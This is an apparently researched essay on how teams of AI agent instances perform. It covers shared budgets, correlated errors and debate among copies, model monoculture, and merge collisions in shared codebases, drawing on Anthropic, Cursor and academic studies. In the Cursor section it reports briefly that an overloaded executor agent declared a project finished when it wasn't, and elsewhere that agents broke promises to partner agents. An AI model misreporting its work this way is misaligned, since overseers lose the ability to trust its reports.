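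Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed that advantage by giving teams and single agents the same budget. They measured success rates, not speed. They tested 260 combinations, covering six sets of tasks, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five arrangements. The arrangements were a single agent, independent agents whose answers a program simply joined, an orchestrator with subagents, peers who debated, and a mixture of the last two.

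On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied very widely between tasks. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with subagents raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One subagent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent agents did 70% worse. A single agent could make a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. When repairing real software, teams did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent.

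Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Such tasks leave less room for improvement, but coordination takes just as much effort. The threshold is imprecise because it comes from a statistical relationship that Kim and colleagues treat as a tendency, not a confirmed effect, after accounting for having only six sets of tasks. Still, it matched the results for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with a test in the two sets they checked separately.

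They also counted turns, the steps in which an agent reasons and responds. Independent agents needed 58% more turns than a single agent, debating peers 263% more, an orchestrator with subagents 285% more, and the mixed arrangement 515% more. Turns grew roughly in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.724 for a team of n agents, so going from five agents to ten about triples them. From this they concluded that, on a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four leaves each agent too little for its own reasoning.

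That limit depends heavily on the budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, or a few pages of text. Four agents sharing it have 1,200 tokens each. An owner who adds an instance normally pays for its tokens as well, so the first instance keeps as many as it had before. The limit varied even within this study. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied discussion without division of labour. Between one and eight instances of the same model took turns commenting on a question for three rounds, each reading everything the others had written. The first instance then gave the answer. Because the instances didn't work in parallel, adding more could improve accuracy but not speed.

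Small models got worse with every added instance. Larger ones often improved up to a point and then declined, and large groups hurt logical reasoning most. In one test in abstract algebra, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B answered 61% of questions correctly with two instances, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers had padded the shorter conversations with filler, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the decline at eight instances. Token use grew with the square of the group's size. Twice as many instances write twice as many comments, and each comment requires reading about twice as much text, so the total is roughly four times as large.

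The accuracy figures are tentative because each subject had only 17 questions, with three attempts at each, so the difference between four instances and eight is four answers out of 51. The models also date from 2024. Still, the same rise and fall appeared when the researchers used AutoGen, a system with a more structured debate. Llama-3.1-70B scored 75% in abstract algebra with four or five instances and 50% with six.

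### Sixteen instances write a compiler

Long software projects, unlike these short tests, contain enough code for many instances to work on at once. The compiler that Anthropic presented in February 2026 is a good example because the project ran out of parallel work halfway through. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from scratch in two weeks. With no orchestrator, each instance picked what seemed to be the next most obvious problem, claimed it by creating a small file, and merged its solution into the shared code. A new session with an empty context then replaced it.

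At first this worked well, because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests and each instance could take a different one. When it passed 99% of them, the instances moved on to real programs, each trying to compile a different small open-source project. They got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, because it is one enormous program that either works or doesn't. All 16 instances ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. They achieved no more than one instance would have, because p in Amdahl's law had dropped almost to zero.

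Carlini got the instances making progress again by changing the test. GCC, an established compiler, could already compile the whole kernel correctly. The new test used GCC for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, the instance could compile more of the files with GCC until it had narrowed down the fault. Each instance now worked on different files and found different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs required another method.

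The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The instances read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to 1, partly because the instance in each new session had to work out the state of the project. Carlini asked the instances to keep notes for their successors and limited how much text the tests printed, so that unneeded output took up less of each context.

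Some instances had ongoing jobs instead of bugs to fix. One merged duplicate code, which the instances often created by writing functions that already existed. Others made the compiler faster, criticised the design or kept the documentation up to date.

The compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation switched off. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this but couldn't fix several of the remaining faults.

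Nobody gave the same project to a single instance, so it isn't known how much faster 16 were. The $20,000 also leaves out the human work. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the environment around the instances, and a person noticed that they were all working on the same thing and found a way to divide the work.

### Sharing results

A team can achieve more than its members would separately if each builds on what the others find. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AIRA2* with an AI research agent built at Meta. The agent entered 30 past machine-learning contests, and its score was the percentage of human competitors it would have beaten. Up to eight workers, each with its own GPU, ran experiments at the same time. A coordinating program kept all their solutions and gave each free worker a promising one to improve.

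Eight workers ran about eight times as many experiments as one. After 3 hours they had an average score of 59.9, while a single worker had reached only 56.8 after 24 hours, with the same total GPU time. That suggests a speed-up of at least eight, with no visible loss to coordination, although the difference between the scores is within the margin of error. The advantage grew to 7.5 points when both had used 144 GPU-hours. Amdahl's law doesn't rule this out, because the eight workers explored more widely by trying several variations on the same solution side by side, rather than dividing one worker's job into smaller pieces.

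The advantage depended on sharing. When eight workers each started from scratch and the system kept the best result, they improved quickly for a few hours and then levelled off at about the score that one worker eventually reached alone. Even with sharing, four workers scored 76.5 after 72 hours and eight scored 76.0, so the extra four added nothing measurable to the final result.

In Anthropic's search for security flaws, described earlier, the 45 coordinating instances found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21. That is a ratio of nearly 13 to 1, but the coordinating instances also used more tokens, and per token their advantage was about 3 to 1. It nearly disappeared in the core code, where both groups searched.

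The total also depends on the length of the run and the model used. The coordinating group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so a longer run would probably have found more than 266. A coordinating group that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41.

The experiment changed both whether the instances could communicate and whether they could choose where to look. A group of independent instances with the same freedom of choice would have separated the two effects, but Anthropic did not report one. The coordinating instances learned to specialise, and Anthropic expects specialisation to beat uncoordinated searching in future. The experiment also measured tokens rather than hours, so it provides little evidence of how much sooner a coordinated search would finish.

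Searching for flaws is also an easy job to share, because an instance that misses one doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic tried a harder case by having groups of 10 to 80 instances spend 12 hours writing a computer game together. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the proposed changes ended up in the game. The drop was steepest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which in groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, largely because each instance kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with real work on shared files. The slowdown that Gunther's law attributes to keeping work consistent therefore depends on the model as well as the job, and a team size that was too large for one generation of models may suit the next. Whichever model wrote them, the games were too fast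 for people to play and had incomprehensible controls.

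## Why identical copies make the same mistakes

The 16 instances in Anthropic's compiler project all tried to fix the same bug because they ran the same model with the same instructions on the same code. Copies can therefore fail as a group even when none has to wait for another.

### Same situation, same choice

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and a program then picks one, partly at random. Instances with the same weights and the same context get the same probabilities. If many options are about equally likely, the instances' outputs will vary, but if one option is far likelier than the rest, most instances will produce it. Owners can turn up the randomness, but this may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) cites research in which neither more randomness nor different prompts fixed the lack of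 variety in code written by a single model.

Anthropic saw the same thing in several of the experiments it described in August 2026. When 30 instances started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them opened a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several instances in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Instances in another group were told to build something impressive, and although they could talk to each other, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

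Copies that choose the same strategy can do harm. Anthropic had instances play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, or betraying the others, but everyone does badly if they all defect. The instances could communicate, yet they settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude, but it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

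### How much evidence a hundred copies provide

Suppose an owner puts a question to N instances and scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let v be the variance of one instance's score. Let r be the correlation between the scores of any two instances, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the total score is the sum of N variances of v and N(N − 1) covariances of rv. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

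v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of M independent instances would have a variance of v/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective team size, the number of independent instances whose average would be equally reliable:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Instances | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
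| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

As N grows, the effective team size approaches 1/r. With r at 0.5, a hundred instances provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and another 900 add almost nothing. The last column uses a measured value from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), which found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of one model answering the same questions repeatedly. Part of that correlation arises because a hard question is hard for every instance, so r depends on the job as well as the model.

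Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a simple model in which all the instances share one outcome with probability r, and otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. If a hundred instances each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is almost never wrong. With r at 0.5, the vote is right only 85% of the time, because half the time all the instances give the same answer, and the vote is then no more accurate than a single instance.

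That is still better than two independent instances could do by voting. Effective team size measures how much the average varies, so two groups with the same effective size can differ in how often their votes succeed.

Correlation also means that when a rare error occurs, many instances make it at the same time. Suppose each of a hundred instances makes a certain mistake in 1% of situations. If they err independently, each situation produces one mistake on average, and more than five at once happen only about once in 2,000 situations. If the instances always act alike, the average is the same, but all hundred make the mistake in one situation out of a hundred and none make it in the rest. If one situation arises each day, a reviewer who can repair five mistakes a day can cope with the independent instances but not with the identical ones. A short trial of identical instances is also likely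 to miss the problem, because it appears in so few situations.

### Debate among copies

Letting the copies discuss a question might help, since one that notices an error can warn the others. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this with teams of up to 30 agents in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling measurements, published in 1913, are the classic example of output per person falling as a group grows.

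Their scaling law lets the correlation change with the size of the team, as r = c × N^(−β). Substituting this into the formula for effective team size gives three possible outcomes for large teams:

- If β is 0, the correlation stays at c, and the effective size can never exceed 1/c. They call this a hard ceiling.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but only in proportion to N^β. With β at 0.25, an owner needs 16 times as many instances to double it.
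- If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of instances.

Most of the work used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on three sets of questions. MMLU-Hard has 724 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and formal logic, GSM-Hard has 1,017 arithmetic word problems, and GPQA has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Each instance answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading what the others had written. In one comparison condition, an instance saw only its own earlier answer, presented as a teammate's. In another, it saw answers to unrelated questions.

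The table shows the results for 30 instances. Effective team size here measures how much their answers vary, from 1 if all 30 are the same to 30 if they all differ.

| Questions | Effective size after debate | Effective size after revising alone | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.1 | 1.2 | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| GSM-Hard | 1.8 | 6.1 | 26.4% | 28.2% |
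| GPQA | 1.2 | 1.3 | 31.8% | 31.3% |

Debate was no more accurate than revising alone, within the margin of error, and it used far more tokens. On the word problems, accuracy started at about 10% and rose with revision, but instances gained as much from rereading their own answers as from reading each other's. Answers varied as much after instances read unrelated answers as after they revised alone, which suggests that a second attempt matters more than anything a teammate contributes.

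The instances did learn from each other. In teams of ten on the word problems, they changed wrong answers to right ones about 18 times as often as the reverse. But they also lost the variety that makes a vote useful, because they copied the most common answer. On GPQA, all 30 debaters ended up agreeing on 76% of the questions. They agreed on a wrong answer for 48% of all questions, so a unanimous team was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

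The variety that remained without debate is less useful than it looks, because on the word problems it consisted largely of different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna scored each instance only as right or wrong, every condition had a hard ceiling, about 1.4 without debate and 1.1 with it.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure conformity bias and traces it to language models' tendency to be too agreeable. Each instance that agrees increases the pressure on the rest to agree, so a group can become certain of a claim that no member was very confident of at the start.

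Most of the models in these debates had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and none of the instances had tools or separate roles. A tool such as a calculator could give an instance a reason to disagree that doesn't come from the shared model. Using a larger model may not help, since a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen had a lower ceiling on all three sets of questions. Five debating instances of a small reasoning model, which got 87% of MMLU-Hard right on its own, had an effective size of 1.02.

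An owner can at least estimate the ceiling from small trials. Results from teams of two, three and five predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5% to 12%. Small trials therefore reveal more about shared errors than about the coordination delays in Gunther's law.

### When each copy knows something different

Copies can start with different information. If each reads a different file, they should have something to tell each other. Psychologists have long tested whether human groups use such differences through hidden-profile experiments, a design that *Consilience* (2026) traces to Stasser and Titus in 1985. In these experiments, the facts that everyone has point to a wrong choice. Each member also has a fact that nobody else knows, and these private facts together reveal the right choice. Human groups spend too much of the discussion on what they all already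 know, and often choose wrongly.

Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 tasks of this kind for AI agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In one, four agents have to choose where a town's residents should shelter. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels across a bridge, that East Town has volunteers at the end of a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the residents should go to North Hill, which they can still reach by the driveway.

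Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Human groups also did worse on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

Discussion helped GPT-4.1 agents less in larger groups. It raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks. Telling the agents to share everything helped, but accuracy still reached only 47%.

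The agents could use the facts once they had them. When every agent had to post all its information in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% on 18 of the tasks. A lighter rule required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sum up the evidence before voting. That raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80% and two Gemini models' to over 70%. Adding an agent told to disagree was unreliable. It doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on another set of tasks but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

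Newer models can do much better without any such rule. In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents chose between two options, and those running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time. The other Claude models scored between 17% and 36%, worse than chance, because most of the group had made up their minds from the shared facts before the private ones came up. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time. Owners who split up the reading among copies should therefore have each copy report what it found before any copy proposes an answer.

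### Monoculture across models and owners

Economists and computer scientists worried about shared mistakes before language models were common. They borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crops if every field grows the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

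In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the second name on a list whose errors have already affected the first firm's choice. If it ranks the candidates itself instead, its ranking is independent of the first firm's. Under the conditions the paper sets out, the top remaining candidate on that independent ranking is better on average than the algorithm's second choice.

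If the algorithm is only a little more accurate, the gain in accuracy doesn't make up for losing that second opinion, and both firms hire worse people on average than if neither had used the algorithm. Each firm still has a reason to adopt it, because part of the loss falls on its rival, which more often finds the best candidates already hired. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, both firms would be better off using it.

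It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the total loss in one such hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Even when the total loss is small, monoculture can seriously harm individuals, such as an applicant whom every employer's algorithm rejects for the same reason.

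Competing firms can also use models from different providers, which would help if those models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues checked this using two public sets of test results, covering 349 and 71 models. In the smaller set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have given 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

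In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random picks would have left out only 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap doesn't measure mistakes alone, but it does show that applicants had far fewer than 20 separate chances.

### Mixing models

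Using several different models reduces shared errors, within limits. Liu's correlation fell from 0.68 for one model answering repeatedly to 0.52 for different models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. By the formula above, four models from different families have an effective size of about 1.7, which is larger than the effective size of 32 samples from one model.

The results in mathematics were better than that small difference suggests. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, a vote among 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, while four different models answering once each reached 70%. The models weren't equally strong, but in a separate comparison that held their accuracy constant, different models still scored 12 to 17 percentage points higher. Different models tend to make different mistakes in mathematics, so their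 wrong answers split the vote and the right answer gets the most votes.

When all four models agreed on an answer, it was right 99.5% of the time on a standard set of mathematics problems, but only 77% of the time on the science questions in GPQA. Liu found that in the shared errors all the models had followed the same habit, such as giving a heat measurement in the unit that textbooks normally use. Models can also be confident in these errors. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were all wrong on six of 46 GPQA questions, and that the wrong answers they shared tended to be ones each model gave consistently.

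A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Mixing leading models from rival companies may add little independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each got over 90% right on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. A group of six leading models and five small open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was worth 3.8 independent judges.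 However, that group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, because the small models' more independent opinions were too often wrong.

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, too, mixing models was the only change that raised the ceiling for all three sets of questions. Teams drawn equally from Qwen, Llama and Ministral had fitted ceilings of 1.9, 2.9 and 1.8, compared with 1.2, 1.7 and 1.2 for Qwen alone. The measured effective size of 30 instances rose less, for example from 1.1 to 1.3 on MMLU-Hard. An owner who can pay for a hundred instances would do better to spread them over several strong models than to use only one model, but the result would still amount to far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

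### What an owner gains from sameness

Identical copies are easier to manage than varied ones. In the example of the 50 programs, the engineer had to test the instructions on only one instance, whereas 50 agents built on different models would have needed 50 rounds of testing. If a fault turns up later, one change to the shared instructions removes it from every new copy, while the people on a team have to unlearn a bad habit one by one. However, testing one copy covers the others only as long as their situations stay similar, and a bad correction also spreads to every new copy.

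Shared mistakes are most dangerous when the copies check each other's work, and matter less when something else reliably checks each copy. If 50 copies share a fault that automatic tests catch, the engineer sees 50 failed tests with one cause and can fix them together.

Copies can also settle on a common choice without talking, as when two rescue teams lose contact and have to guess where to meet. Economists call an option that stands out to everyone a focal point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, where players tried to choose the same answer as each other. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on local culture. When prompted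 to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better.

More reasoning didn't help the models match each other's choices, and sometimes made them match less often. One model wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. Groups of models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups, so an owner who mixes models to get independent judgements loses some of their ability to coordinate without communicating. That ability isn't always welcome, since agents selling for rival firms can use it to match prices. It also doesn't help when the copies need to choose different things, such as different bugs to fix.

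## How copies collide in shared work

Copies that need to do different things often work on something they all share, such as a code repository, a database, a job queue or a disk. Anything that several instances can change is called shared state. Fifty instances rewriting one program have far more shared state than fifty instances each updating a separate program.

Instances can wait for each other or do the same work twice. They can make changes that are each correct but wrong in combination, use up a shared resource, or receive orders that can't all be carried out. A remedy for one of these collisions may not help with another. For example, giving every instance its own files doesn't help when the disk is overloaded.

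### Waiting and duplicated work

Before Cursor could run hundreds of agents on one project in January 2026, it tried several arrangements that failed. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the first. All agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor used a lock that only one agent could hold at a time. An agent had to take the lock before writing to the file and release it afterwards.

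Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Gunther's law accounts for such delays, but the agents made them worse by holding the lock for too long or forgetting to release it. Some crashed while holding it, and others wrote to the file without taking the lock. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting didn't help. The instances in Anthropic's compiler project also claimed tasks, but each claim was a separate small file, so claiming one task didn't stop other instances from claiming different ones.

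Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic writes. Any agent could read the file at any time, and a write failed only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. Suppose two agents both see that task 12 is free. The first writes its claim. The second agent's write then fails because the file has changed, so that agent rereads the file and picks another task. Neither waits for a lock, and an agent that crashes doesn't block the rest.

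This worked more reliably, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for making the whole program work, and they stayed busy for long periods without making progress. Better access to the task list couldn't fix this, because the agents were choosing the wrong tasks from it.

So Cursor gave agents different roles. A planner set out the approach, an executor led the work and handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. Many of the coordination problems disappeared, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt to what the workers discovered. Cursor then had the executor plan as well. With so many duties, the executor began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and say the project was finished when it wasn't.

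In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can start subplanners, which each take full responsibility for one part and can divide it further. Workers don't communicate with each other. Each completes one task in its own copy of the code and sends the planner a report with any concerns and unexpected findings. Hundreds of workers ran this way for about a week and wrote a browser of more than a million lines. They peaked at around 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

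Cursor also removed two controls that had slowed the workers down. One was an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the work, which hundreds of workers had to queue for. The other was a rule that every commit had to be free of errors. A single typo could halt the project because many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and overwrite each other's repairs. Lin found it better to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and have an agent clean them up before a release.

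That tolerance had limits. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares this system with a later one on a new job, writing the database engine SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both systems had the same models and time limit. The table shows the runs with the model Grok 4.5. A merge conflict occurs when version-control software can't combine two changes automatically.

| | Old system | New system |
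|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cursor paused it before two hours | 80% of a hidden test suite passed in four hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages the code was divided into | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The old system produced commits about 70 times as fast as the new one, so commit count is a poor measure of progress. The old system did better with other models, reaching as much as 77% in four hours, but it still duplicated work. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

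In the new system, planners make the design decisions themselves and may decide each question in only one part of the plan. Agents record these decisions in shared documents that the code refers to. A neutral agent now resolves merge conflicts. In January Lin had thought workers could do this themselves, but they turned out to tend to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor also brought back a kind of lock. When workers report that a file has grown too large, the system blocks changes to that one file until another agent has split it up. Cursor introduced these changes together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

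### Changes that work alone and fail together

Suppose an online shop's software has a function called order_total, which returns the price of an order in dollars. To get rid of rounding errors, one instance changes the function to return whole cents and corrects all the existing code that uses it, and every test passes. Meanwhile, another instance is adding refunds in its own, slightly older copy of the code. Its new code calls order_total, gets 20 for a $20 order, and refunds $20, so its tests pass too.

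The two instances edited different files, so the version-control software merges their work without a warning. The next customer to return a $20 order receives $2,000. Neither instance made a mistake in the code it could see. The refund tests would reveal the fault only if someone ran them again after the merge.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. A textual conflict arises when two changes affect the same lines, or when one deletes a file that the other edits, and the version-control software reports it. In a build conflict, the changes merge but the program no longer compiles. This could have happened if the first instance had made order_total require a currency and the refund code hadn't supplied one. In a semantic conflict, such as the refund error, the program runs but does the wrong thing.

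Textual conflicts are the easiest to count. Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) that coding agents had made on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request. In 99.5% of these overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, such as Codex. The researchers tried merging one such pair from each of 601 projects, and 19.8% of them had a textual conflict.

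Larger changes conflict more often. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, tried merging 107,026 agent pull requests into the code each was meant to change, and 27.67% conflicted. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines and nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines. They left out pull requests that projects had already accepted, so the rate for all agent changes may be lower.

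An owner can't rule out textual conflicts by checking that two instances edited different files. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) found in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* that 79 of 167 conflicts arose between pull requests with no file in common. The pull requests had often started from different versions of the code, so merging them also brought in whatever had changed between those versions. A trial merge typically took 0.02 seconds. The researchers recommend running one on every pair when it is that fast, though it would still miss the refund error.

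#### Two agents, two features

Finding semantic conflicts requires running the combined program. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) did this with 652 tasks based on open-source software. In each task, two agents added different features to separate copies of the same code and could message each other. The researchers had written a joint solution for every set of features, so they knew the features were compatible. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a working combination about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. In a test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

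Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents used them to agree on who would edit which lines. Those that sent a plan in their first turn had merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. But agents could agree on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one failed run, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code would pass to each other's features.

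The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down. In 42%, an agent explained what it was doing but its partner acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in the remaining 26%, the agents communicated poorly, such as by leaving a question unanswered. The work could be shared successfully. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

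#### Almost never, or almost always

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, got two very different results with a benchmark called STALE. They counted a collision only when a test passed with each change alone and failed with both. They first took 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a widely used tool for building websites, and had agents do the two tasks in each pair separately. They found one collision in 834 runs.

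Then they built 36 cases from 12 of Django's functions. In each case, a script changed a function, for example by renaming it, while an agent that hadn't seen the change wrote new code that used the function. This time 105 of 108 runs (97%) ended in a collision.

Most of the difference comes from how they selected the cases. Django's developers had already reviewed and accepted the past changes, and had probably made them compatible while doing so. Xia and colleagues also had to discard pairs that conflicted textually, about 36% of the candidates in one batch. The changes in each remaining pair edited at least one file in common, but one didn't necessarily rely on anything the other altered. In the constructed cases, one change always relied on something the other altered, so an agent working from the old version was almost certain to fail. Neither percentage measures how often collisions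 happen in ordinary work. That would require records of what parallel agents produced before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

Their first attempt at grading had also shown far too many collisions in the past changes. They had run only its own task's tests on each separate change, but both tasks' tests on the combination. If a change broke the other task's tests by itself, the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like a collision. To know whether copies are colliding, an owner has to run the same tests on each change alone and on the two together.

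In the constructed cases, a short message describing the finished change prevented the collision in 82% of runs. The researchers generated that message from the script, so it was complete and correct, and the agent had it before starting work. Agents working at the same time have to write such messages themselves, about unfinished code.

#### Messages that arrive too late

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested whether agents could do that. They created 155 pairs of tasks. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to fit together, as when one agent's function returns data that the other agent's code has to read. In contradictory pairs, the obvious solutions clash, although a joint solution exists. For example, one agent has to make a list's sorting ignore capitalization, the other has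 to add an option to sort in reverse, and both rewrite the same line.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in the 85 pairs it attempted. The last column gives token use for contradictory pairs, relative to one agent doing both tasks.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent works after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
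| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Both work at once and know that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Both work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Both work at once, with messages and both tasks' descriptions | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

Three open-weight models, each tested in two coding programs, showed the same pattern. Their average success rate on contradictory pairs fell from 60% for one agent with both tasks to 19% for two unaware agents.

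In contradictory pairs, 88% of the agents' conversations dealt with the code in dispute. But the agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. By the time they read a message, they had often already written the conflicting code.

When each agent knew the other's task from the start, the agents in most conversations on contradictory task pairs agreed to make one of them responsible for the disputed code. These runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for other runs. Some of that gap may exist because agents agree on an owner more easily when the task is simple. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew, which removes the benefit of having two agents.

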